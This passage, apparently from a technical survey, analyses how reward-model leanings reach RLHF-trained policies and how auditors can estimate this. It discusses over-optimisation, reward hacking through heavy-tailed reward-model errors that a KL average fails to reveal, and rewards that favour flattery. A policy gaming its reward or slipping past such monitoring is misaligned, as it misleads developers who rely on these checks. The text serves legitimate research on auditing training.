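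Inheritance also changes what a developer can achieve by lowering β. Suppose the starting model says "freedom" 90 percent of the time and "love" the other 10 percent. To make the two equally common, h must favour "love" by (α + β)·log 9. With no inheritance and a β of 0.1, that is 0.22 points, and it approaches zero as β does. With an α of 0.1, it is 0.44 points and stays above 0.22 however small β gets, because lowering β weakens the penalty for departing from the starting model but leaves that model's influence on the reward unchanged. Inheritance would make the shift easier only if α were negative. If α were −β, the reward would cancel the reference policy out of the formula, and Xiao and colleagues use an entropy term to do this deliberately.

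Christian and colleagues left open how the higher scores for common words interact with the KL penalty. This derivation implies that if the extra score rises with the starting model's log-probability, it acts as a positive α, and a weaker penalty strengthens its effect. But a word's frequency in English is only a rough guide to that probability. For example, "the" is one of the most frequent words but is almost never the whole answer to a question. To predict the effect on a policy, an auditor would need to measure how scores vary with the starting model's log-probabilities for its own answers to a prompt, holding quality fixed.

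The inherited term is an assumption. Nothing in a reward model's design adds log π_b to the score, and the layer that computed those probabilities has usually been removed. The evidence for inheritance is about how groups of words rank, but it doesn't establish that the relationship is linear or how large α is.

### Whether people prefer predictable text

People's preferences could put the same term into the reward. If labelers like familiar, predictable wording, a reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would score such wording higher, whatever its base model. Zhang and colleagues call this preference typicality bias. They cite psychological research that found people like things more after repeated exposure and judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process.

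They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under a pretrained model. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer whose average log-probability was one standard deviation higher than the other's was rated more helpful about 59 percent of the time.

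The regression shows a clear association but doesn't establish its cause, because it held only correctness fixed. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, relevance or completeness, and a clear, relevant answer is probably easier for a language model to predict. In a second test, *Verbalized Sampling* reports that five pretrained models gave the preferred answer in a pair the higher probability 51.6 to 61.7 percent of the time across four preference datasets. This too could mean either that annotators reward typical text or that pretrained models tend to give better answers higher probability. GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets, so not all of the preferences were human.

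The estimate also can't be put directly into the formula. In the exponent 1 + α/β, α multiplies the log-probability of the whole answer, but the 0.57 multiplies an average per token. With α = 0.57, the exponent for answers of T tokens is therefore 1 + α/(βT). If β is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for one-token answers, which turns a 60/40 split into 94/6. For 100-token answers it is 1.06, which turns 60/40 into 61/39. If β is 0.01, the exponent for 100-token answers is 1.57, and the split becomes 65/35. So if the estimate is right, typicality bias matters a lot for long answers only when the penalty is very weak. The effect on one-word answers could be enormous, but the estimate comes from full-length answers and may not apply to them.

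Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, provide some evidence from actual training. They had the successive versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories, and measured how predictable these were to the pretrained model of the other family. After supervised fine-tuning, the stories were 9 percent less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 25 percent less for Zephyr. After preference training with DPO, the reductions were 7 and 24 percent. Nearly all the narrowing therefore came before the models had learned from any preferences. A strong typicality bias in the preference data should have made the stories more predictable at the second stage as well. (OLMo-2's DPO stories did become much more familiar to its own final model, so preference training changed the writing in a way that a stranger's model didn't register as more predictable.)

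The pair also asked each version to judge which of two stories was better. Training didn't raise any judge's preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point, although with only ten story prompts they couldn't rule out an increase of about five points for the most unequal pairs of stories. These judges were language models choosing between two options, which is a different task from scoring them as a reward model does. Still, the results show that a model's writing can become much more predictable while its judgements hardly change.

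Other later work casts doubt on typicality bias as a general explanation for repetitive answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared how often two answers to the same question match for language models and for people. On survey questions, answers from three of the four instruction-tuned models they tested matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. On programming tasks, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. These results are compatible with a positive α, because a policy can be less varied than its starting model and still more varied than people. But an auditor who finds typicality bias can't assume that the trained model will be more repetitive than people.

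Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy: asking a chatbot for several answers along with their probabilities. They report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it about as good as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, they covered 87 percent of the possibilities if it was asked for probabilities and 93 percent if it wasn't. These results weaken the case for the remedy but don't affect the estimate of α. The remedy's success is also only weak evidence for typicality bias, since asking for a list should produce more variety whatever made the single answers alike.

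### Separating inheritance from human preference

An isolated audit measures only the total score r. For any value of α, some h makes h + α·log π_b equal to the observed scores, so the scores alone can't determine how much of them came from the base model. Finding that scores rise with log π_b doesn't settle this either, because they would rise if the reward model had inherited the base model's leaning, if labelers liked predictable text, or if good answers were more predictable.

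Comparing reward models built on different base models helps isolate the base model's influence, if the developer trains both on the same data and puts their scores on the same scale. When an auditor subtracts one set of scores from the other, whatever both models learned from the labelers cancels. The remainder must come from the base models, including any differences in how they generalise from the data. The controlled runs with Llama and Gemma are therefore more convincing than the survey of ten public models.

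Subtraction also removes any preference that the base models share. Developers train most language models on much the same public text, so a preference common to Llama, Gemma and Qwen would look like a human preference that all three reward models had learned. A difference between two reward models doesn't show which is closer to human preferences, so the auditor has to ask people to compare the same answers. If their choices match the gap between two scores, the gap is accurate even if the reward model inherited it from its base model.

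Saved versions of one reward model from different points in its training can also be compared. If "choice" rises during training, as it did in the Gemma-based model, the preference data probably caused it. A word that stays where it was is harder to interpret, because the labelers may have agreed with the base model or the data may have had no bearing on that word.

On ordinary answers, inheritance seems to be weaker than on one-word questions. *RewardBench 2* compared how reward models ranked answers that eight language models had written to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked the answers of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, and the effect remained after accounting for the training data. (The same benchmark's authors found that RLHF works better when reward model and policy share a base model, which gives developers a reason to choose the combination that doubles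 a leaning.)

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar without relying on who wrote the answers. For 4,800 answers, it calculated how much more likely each was under one language model than under the median of nine others, and correlated this with the scores of five reward models. Comparing against the median removes the predictability that all the language models agree on. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but some pairs of reward model and language model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. The study pooled answers to different prompts, but only score differences within a prompt affect training, so the relevant correlations could be larger or smaller. A negative correlation also means that a reward model penalises a language model's style, which simple inheritance from that model wouldn't explain.

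Auditors can't rely on studying many reward models to average out the influence of the base models, because public reward models come from few of them. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), versions of Llama 3 accounted for half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024. Shared base models may be part of the reason when such reward models agree with one another more than with people, as the ten in the original token search did.

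## Whether training reaches the policy the formula describes

The formula's predictions assume that training reaches the KL-regularised optimum. In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps, the policy learns only from answers it samples, and many developers now leave out the KL penalty. The trained policy may therefore barely change even when the reward model clearly prefers "freedom" to "love" and the formula predicts a large shift.

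### Reward variance

A policy learns from differences between the scores of its own answers. If its likely answers to a prompt all score about the same, small changes in their probabilities make almost no difference to the average reward. The objective is then flat, and the training algorithm gets little indication of how to adjust the weights. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the spread of scores with the reward variance:

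Var_π[r] = E[ (r(x,y) − E[r])² ] = ½·E[ (r(x,y) − r(x,y′))² ]

Here y and y′ are independent answers from the policy π to the same prompt x.

Suppose a policy says "freedom" with probability p and "love" otherwise, and "freedom" scores g points higher. The reward variance is p(1 − p)g². If training adjusts the log-odds by gradient ascent with no KL penalty, p rises at a rate proportional to

g·p²(1 − p)²

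The KL-regularised optimum multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting probability p, but the time needed to reach it depends heavily on p. A policy takes about 8 times as long to reach 50 percent from a starting share of 1 percent as from 10 percent, and about 750,000 times as long from one in ten million as from 10 percent. Some of the rare words near the top of an exhaustive token search would therefore stay rare in any realistic training run, even if β were small enough to make them common at the optimum.

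The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks the way people do. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy nearly always gives one of three polite answers, which score 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, and almost never gives a rude one, which scores −5. If people rank the four answers in the same order, the reward model is perfectly accurate on them. An auditor who compares the polite answers with the rude one will find a wide gap in score. But the policy will learn very slowly, because the answers it usually gives hardly differ in score.

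Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger. The bound applies to any reward, including the true reward the reward model is supposed to approximate.

Razin and colleagues also prove that accuracy can't make up for low variance. For any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with another that ranks almost every pair wrongly raises it quickly. The inaccurate one works because it gives a high score to one good answer that the policy already gives fairly often. The best reward model also depends on the policy. They construct two reward models and two groups of starting policies such that each reward model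 improves a different group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly.

The proofs about accuracy and about different policies assume that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, which is not true of a neural network. All three proofs assume exact gradients, whereas real algorithms estimate them from samples. None of this applies to best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

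### Reward variance in experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues let the public reward model ArmoRM stand in for human judgement. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained five reward models on the labels. The models differed in how many of the pairs came from the starting policy, a fine-tuned version of the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia, and how many came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with the gaps between its scores compressed, so that it still ranked every pair correctly. The team put all the scores on the same scale before comparing them. These are the results for some of the reward models:

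| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The team then trained the policy on each reward model and measured how much its ArmoRM score improved after one pass through the training prompts. The improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Training on the compressed version of ArmoRM raised the score much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model could raise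 the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM itself.

These correlations rest on six reward models, one of which the team built to have low variance. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rose together, so those models provide little evidence about which matters more. They do show that a fixed test set can mislead, because the one trained on none of the policy's answers did best on UltraFeedback and worst on the answers it would have to score during the policy's training.

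A second experiment trained several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families with each of four public reward models, including versions of GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the pair whose highest-scoring words were "love" and "freedom". The reward model that produced the largest improvement differed from policy to policy. The least accurate of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Policies trained with it learned to score highly on it, but they were not the best when scored by ArmoRM.

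The same preference in a reward model's scores can therefore take effect at very different speeds in different policies. Developers usually train for only a few passes, so two policies that share a reward model and a β may stop at different distances from their optima. An auditor cannot predict these distances from the variance of scores over their own list of answers, because a policy may never write most of those answers.

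### How well isolated scores predict trained policies

If a reward model's scores measured in isolation determined what training does, reward models that do well on benchmarks would produce better policies. Several teams have tested this, but nearly all of them measured the quality of answers rather than the values in them, so their results are only indirect evidence about values.

Benchmark scores predict the results of best-of-n sampling well. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 answers from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared best-of-n sampling with PPO training. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each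 served in turn as the true reward, and they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy lost by optimising one of the other nine instead. Accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n sampling and at 0.64 with the outcome of PPO.

Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, which seems harsh for correlations of that size. More convincingly, they report that reward models with nearly the same accuracy led to quite different policies. They suggest that best-of-n sampling is easier to predict because it changes the policy less. KL divergences from the starting policy support this explanation, since picking the best of 16 answers produces a divergence of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats, whereas Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats in their sentiment task.

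Measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers did not consistently improve Wen and colleagues' predictions, although it would have helped in Razin and colleagues' experiments. The difference may come from how the two teams trained their reward models. Randomly flipped labels should make a reward model less accurate on all kinds of answers, while a reward model that was never trained on a policy's answers may be especially inaccurate on those. A developer's reward model could have either problem.

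*RewardBench 2* found a sharper difference between selection and training. The team trained Tülu 3 8B SFT using PPO with a β of 0.05 and 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability. Reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 raised that average to roughly the same level, around 60. But some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved it. These either were built from a different starting model than the policy or were trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run. The gap remained when the team lowered β to 0.0325.

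The mismatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares its pretrained model with Tülu 3, so a difference in post-training alone was enough to cause trouble. The benchmark paper does not establish why. One plausible reason is that best-of-n sampling uses the reward model only to score the starting policy's answers, while PPO moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. Whatever the cause, an auditor can't assume that a reward model that selects good answers from a policy will also train it well.

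Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the trained policies. They used nine leading reward models to choose between answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then trained a copy of that model on each reward model's choices with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. The reward models' agreement with earlier votes on the same site predicted the results best, and the paper's new benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error.

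The 0.77 probably overstates how well the benchmark predicts the outcome, because the team looked for the best predictor among 12 measures in 12 domains with only nine policies to predict. Frick and colleagues also note that they tested one starting model and a training method that doesn't sample from the policy as it changes. They found, more generally, that a reward model's score in its worst domain predicted the outcome better than its average score did. A policy can exploit any weak area, so an audit that averages over topics may miss the one it exploits.

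Style often misleads reward models. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares correct and incorrect answers written in short, long and heavily formatted versions. One reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a version that named the wrong quantum phenomenon, and 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake. The best reward model overall chose the correct answer 89 percent of the time when style favoured it, but only 46.6 percent when the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style.

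Liu and colleagues also examined four reward models and the policies that another team had trained on them with PPO. The reward models that were better at ignoring style led to policies whose ratings depended less on style. This is one of the few results in which a specific leaning, rather than general quality, carries over from reward model to policy, but it comes from only four cases. On tests of mathematics, code and safety, scores on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.55 with policy performance (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench.

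*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark closest to a study of values. Each pair contains two good answers to a question about art, lifestyle or society, but only one meets a particular user's stated needs. Human raters gave both kinds of answer similar marks for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. For meeting the user's needs, they gave the matching answers about 4.9 out of 5 and the others 1.5. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in at most 76 percent of pairs in any subject.

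Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to train a small policy with PPO. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and the results was 0.37, and 0.26 for best-of-n sampling, though they describe the benchmark as a faithful predictor. With six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant at the usual level. The team reports narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but these don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few reward models. The study therefore leaves open whether scores from testing reward models in isolation predict how well a policy will serve particular people's preferences.

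Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They worked with T5, a family of small language models, and stopped training whenever the policy moved too far from its starting point. On one of their three tasks, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one, as the theory of reward variance would suggest, but on another it gave less varied rewards. Reward models also judged the policies, with accuracies of only 70 to 78 percent, so judging errors may explain part of the paradox.

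### Over-optimisation

Slow training leaves a policy short of the optimum, but fast training can produce a worse one if the reward model is wrong. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model. They trained other reward models on its choices, then optimised policies against those models. The learned reward models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Wen and colleagues' method of using one reward model to evaluate another comes from this work.

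A simple calculation shows which errors cause a fall. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error. Among the reference policy's answers, both follow normal distributions, with variances σ_q² and σ_e². Ideal training then has these effects:

average quality rises by σ_q²/β

average error rises by σ_e²/β

KL(π*‖π_ref) = (σ_q² + σ_e²) / (2β²)

If quality and error both have variance 1 and β is 1, the average score rises by two points, one from better quality and one from error. Lowering β increases both gains in the same proportion, so quality keeps improving. Quality can fall only if the errors tend to raise the scores of poor answers relative to good ones. If quality and error have covariance c, average quality changes by (σ_q² + c)/β, which is negative only if c is below −σ_q².

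Wen and colleagues used similar assumptions to predict how much over-optimisation would occur at each level of reward model accuracy. Their reward models did not follow the prediction closely, and some with similar accuracy led to very different amounts of over-optimisation. Evidently, test-set accuracy gives too little information about where a reward model's errors are.

A KL penalty offers much less protection if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t points is 1/t². Answers with errors above a million points then have a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference policy. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by at least 1,000 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats from the reference policy. The other 999 answers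 can be as good or bad as before. Policies that favor rarer and larger errors can raise the average score without limit while keeping the KL divergence close to zero. The total Z(x) in the formula for the optimum is then infinite at every β, so no optimal policy exists.

With normally distributed errors this can't happen, because extreme errors are so rare that the KL penalty for reaching them outweighs the gain in reward. Real reward models have bounded scores, so for them the danger is a few answers whose errors are very large compared with β. Even the 4.9-point lead of the string containing "LIFE." could make that string the usual answer at a β of 0.1. The average KL divergence can also fail to reveal the problem. A developer who monitors only that average would see 0.02 nats and conclude that the policy had hardly moved.

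More recent experiments show over-optimisation at modest distances. Frick and colleagues had reward models choose among up to 32 answers to programming problems, which moves a policy by no more than 2.5 nats. Several reward models picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that did well on UltraFeedback but poorly on the policy's own answers tended to cause over-optimisation. Someone auditing a reward model for values usually has no gold reward to show when further optimisation starts to make answers worse. The auditor may find sensible preferences on every tested answer while training moves the policy towards untested ones.

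### Training without a KL penalty

Many recent training recipes have no KL penalty. A survey of reasoning models, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists five projects that dropped it, including DAPO and Xiaomi's MiMo, and two that kept it and also reported good results. The developers of the Skywork-OR1 model compared training with and without the penalty. With it, the policy's divergence from the reference policy soon fell almost to zero and its results on a mathematics competition stopped improving, so they removed the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, says that removing the penalty is common practice and caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because it requires a second copy of the model, which did not fit in the memory of their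 two GPUs.

These recipes mostly use tasks with checkable answers. A program that tests whether an answer is correct has far fewer exploitable errors than a learned reward model, so Olmo 3 is weak evidence that removing the penalty is safe when a reward model supplies the scores. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, keeps a penalty with a weight of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation.

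Without a penalty, the starting model still affects the result of training on checkable tasks, because many correct answers tie for the top score. The formula would instead suggest that the policy collapses onto the top-scoring answer, whatever the starting model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that if every answer scores 0 or 1, idealised policy training without a penalty converges to the policy closest to its start, in KL divergence, among those that always succeed. If the model can represent any distribution, that policy is the starting policy with its incorrect answers removed and the rest kept in the same proportions. The KL-regularised optimum approaches the same policy as β shrinks to zero.

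Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by algebra 30 percent of the time and by a diagram 10 percent of the time, and otherwise fails. After ideal training it uses algebra 75 percent of the time and a diagram 25 percent. Both methods earn the same reward, so the three-to-one preference for algebra comes entirely from the starting model, and an audit of the reward would find no preference. A learned reward model is unlikely to score both methods exactly the same, and without that tie this result doesn't apply.

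Shenfeld and colleagues also compared GRPO without a penalty to supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then measured its performance on unrelated tests. When the two methods reached the same level of success on the new task, the model trained with GRPO had forgotten much less. The KL divergence between the model before and after training, measured on the new task, explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. It explained 96 percent in a small image-recognition experiment, where the team could train to completion.

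To find out why reinforcement learning stayed closer, the team varied two features of the training method on the chemistry task. Policies trained on their own answers stayed near their starting point, while those trained on other models' answers moved farther, whether or not the method also penalised wrong answers. Lambert explains that a policy sampling its own answers can only reinforce answers that were already reasonably likely, so each update changes it little.

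This is good evidence that a run without a penalty can still preserve much of its starting model. But "closer" means closer than a model trained with supervised fine-tuning, which can move a model very far. Many small updates can also add up to a large change. Shenfeld and colleagues used models with at most 7 billion parameters and rewards of 0 or 1, and they say the behaviour of the largest models remains unknown. They did not test the models' values.

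Dropping the penalty can also make training fail. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained from scratch with GRPO got worse over time when rewards were rare and there was no penalty. Training stabilised when a penalty kept the models close to the recent version of the policy that had generated the training answers. This penalty had little to do with preserving a starting model's leanings, since these models began with none worth preserving.

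Adding a reference model does not always prevent failure either. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained language models directly on ranked answers, using a loss related to DPO that compares average log-probabilities per token. One model based on Llama 2 ranked the best answer first in 99.5 percent of unseen lists, but when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless token "textt". The same kind of collapse occurred in 14 of 17 base models. Training had lowered the log-probabilities of good and bad answers together, by tens of nats per token in some runs. This barely affected the loss, which depends only on differences between answers.

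Adding a reference model to this loss did not prevent the collapse. Standard DPO avoided it in the same tests, apparently because its loss stops pushing answers apart much sooner. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked unseen answers best tended to write answers that two public reward models scored lower. An auditor who infers an implicit reward from a model's probabilities for prepared answers could therefore find excellent preferences even if the model can't write a sentence.

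### What "KL-constrained" means in 2026

Even when a recipe includes a KL penalty, it may not be the one in the formula. Early RLHF subtracted the penalty from the reward for the whole answer. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), penalties on individual tokens became popular as reasoning models began to write much longer answers. GRPO adds such a penalty to the training loss for each token separately. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that the choice of one token affects how far the policy will diverge on later tokens, and that the separate penalties ignore this effect. A developer can therefore report a β without training towards the KL-regularised optimum for that β.

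Methods also differ in which model they measure the penalty from. *EMA Policy Gradient* proposes replacing the frozen reference policy with a moving average of the policy's recent weights. Like a penalty measured from a recent version of the policy, this slows training without limiting how far the policy can eventually move.

In 2026, "KL-constrained" may describe a policy tied to a frozen starting model, one tied to its own recent past, or one that stayed close to the starting model because it learned from its own answers and training was short. The formula with the published β applies only to the first, and only if training ran long enough. For the others, an auditor needs to measure the distance between the starting model and the finished policy on prompts about the values in question, because a policy trained mainly on mathematics may have changed a lot in how it writes proofs but hardly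 at all in what it calls the highest good.

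## Tests that need no new training run

An auditor who has both the reward model and the starting model can predict a good deal about the effects of training without running it. The reward model's scores for the starting model's own answers show which traits ideal training would make more common. If the developer has also released the trained policy, the auditor can compare it with the starting model to see what changed.

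| Test | What the auditor needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Answers from the reference policy and their scores | Whether light training makes a trait more common |
| Reweighting | The same, and β | How common a trait is at the KL-regularised optimum |
| Best-of-n sampling | Answers from the reference policy and their scores | How common a trait is among the top-scoring answers |
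| Decoding-time realignment | Token probabilities from the reference policy and the trained policy | How common a trait would be with a different β |
| Implicit reward | The same token probabilities | Which answers training favoured |

### Estimating the covariance from samples

The auditor samples answers to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model, and has a person or a language model mark which ones have the trait being tested. Light training changes the trait's frequency in proportion to the covariance of trait and reward. If a share p of the answers have the trait, this covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in average score between answers with and without it.

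Suppose a policy has ten equally likely answers to a prompt. Two score 0, three score 0.5, three score 1, one scores 1.5 and one scores 3. Four answers flatter the user, with scores of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5. The flattering answers average 1.0 and the others 0.83, so the covariance between flattery and score is 0.24 × 0.17, or 0.04. Light training therefore makes flattery slightly more common. With a β of 5, its share rises from 40 to 40.3 percent.

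A real policy has too many possible answers to score them all, so the estimate comes from a sample and has a sampling error. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the standard error of the gap is √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of answers with and without the trait. When a tenth of answers have the trait, 200 samples give a standard error of 0.24, too large to tell a gap of 0.3 from zero. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,100 samples, or about 10,000 if only one answer in a hundred has the trait. The auditor should also estimate the covariance for each prompt separately and then average, because pooling the answers first would mix in score differences between prompts, which have no effect on training.

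Shapira and colleagues avoided the shortage of rare answers by instructing language models to write answers, half agreeing with the user and half correcting the user. They used two models so that the result would depend less on one model's habits. An auditor who uses this method still needs ordinary samples to estimate p and to check that the policy's unprompted answers show a similar gap.

Mistakes in marking the trait matter too. If the marker gets a share e of answers wrong at random, the estimated covariance is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so a 10 percent error rate reduces it by a fifth. Errors that depend on the answer are worse, because if the marker mistakes long answers for flattering ones, the estimate will partly measure how the reward model scores length.

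The sign of the covariance is a reliable guide only when the penalty is strong. If scores within each group are roughly normally distributed, with variances v₁ for answers with the trait and v₀ for the others, ideal training changes the trait's log-odds by

gap/β + (v₁ − v₀)/(2β²)

Suppose answers with the trait score 0.3 higher on average, but answers without it vary more, with a variance of 1.2 rather than 1. Training then spreads the trait if β is above 0.33 and suppresses it if β is lower. Auditors should therefore report the spread of scores in each group as well as the averages. Shapira and colleagues took the whole distribution into account by calculating the average of exp(r/β) in each group for values of β from 1 down to 0.01. They first subtracted each prompt's mean score but did not rescale the scores, because rescaling would make β mean different things on different prompts.

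### Computing the optimum

An auditor who knows β can estimate the KL-regularised optimum. For a closed list of answers, such as the options in a survey question, the auditor multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score for that answer, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

GRM-Llama3.2-3B scored "freedom" at 3.36, "loyalty" at 2.36 and lower-case "love" at 2.28. Suppose the reference policy gives these answers 20, 5 and 75 percent of the time. The optimal policy gives them 42, 4 and 54 percent of the time with a β of 1, and 68, 2 and 30 percent with a β of 0.5. "Loyalty" becomes rarer even though it outscores "love", because its score is below the policy's average.

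The result is exact only for a policy that can give no answers outside the list. A real policy might write "LOVE", which scored 3.25, or a whole sentence. The auditor should check how much of the reference policy's probability the list covers.

For open-ended answers, the auditor can sample from the reference policy and reweight. Each sampled answer gets a weight w = exp(r/β), and the trait's estimated share at the optimum is the total weight of the answers that have it divided by the total weight of all answers. The estimate is poor when a few answers have most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

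n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

It equals the number of samples when all weights are equal, and 1 when a single answer has all the weight. These are the results for the ten answers from the flattery example:

| β | Effective sample size | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 40% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 8% |
| 0.25 | 1.01 | 0.3% |

The positive covariance correctly predicted that flattery would increase slightly under light training, but at a β of 1 flattery has already become less common. This happens because the answer that scores 3 does not flatter, and it replaces the other answers as the penalty weakens.

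These shares are exact if the policy can write only these ten answers. If the ten are a sample from a much larger range, the last two rows are estimates that depend almost entirely on one answer. If that answer had flattered the user, the estimates would have been 97 percent with a β of 0.5 and over 99.9 percent with a β of 0.25.

Drawing more samples makes reweighting practical only for policies that stay within about two nats of the reference policy. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the effective sample size is about n·exp(−σ²/β²). That is 37 percent of the samples when β equals σ, 1.8 percent when β is half of σ, and 0.01 percent when β is a third of σ. This share also equals exp(−2·KL), where KL is the optimal policy's divergence from the reference policy. For a policy 10 nats away, the distance Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their sentiment task, one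 effective sample would require about half a billion answers.

Rare answers can make the method fail without warning. Suppose a policy gives one answer once in ten million times, and that answer scores 2 while all others score 0. With a β of 0.1, the answer's odds grow by a factor of 485 million, so the optimal policy gives it 98 percent of the time. A sample of 10,000 answers would almost certainly miss it. All the weights would then be equal, the effective sample size would be at its maximum of 10,000, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that training changes nothing.

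A real training run might never sample that answer either, and then the estimate would describe the trained policy better than the true optimum does. An auditor who already suspects a particular answer can check it without waiting for it to appear in a sample, provided the reference policy's probabilities are available. The auditor calculates π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β) for that answer and compares it with the average weight of the sampled answers. In this example, the suspected answer's value is 48.5 and the average is 1. The same check would show whether any of the strange strings that Christian and colleagues found by gradient search could dominate a given policy's output.

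### Best-of-n sampling as a stand-in for training

Best-of-n sampling requires neither probabilities nor β. The auditor runs it many times on the reference policy. If the trait is more common among the kept answers than among all answers, the reward model selects for it. Shapira and colleagues prove that the trait's share changes by

n · Cov_ref( g, U^(n−1) )

where g is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, and U is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. As n grows, the result depends more and more on the very highest-scoring answers.

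To compare this with training, one needs to know how far it moves the policy. Many researchers have used the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not, as earlier work had assumed, the exact divergence.

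The bound is nearly exact when the n answers are almost certain to all be different. Beirami and colleagues show that it exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. The formula should therefore work well for paragraph-length answers.

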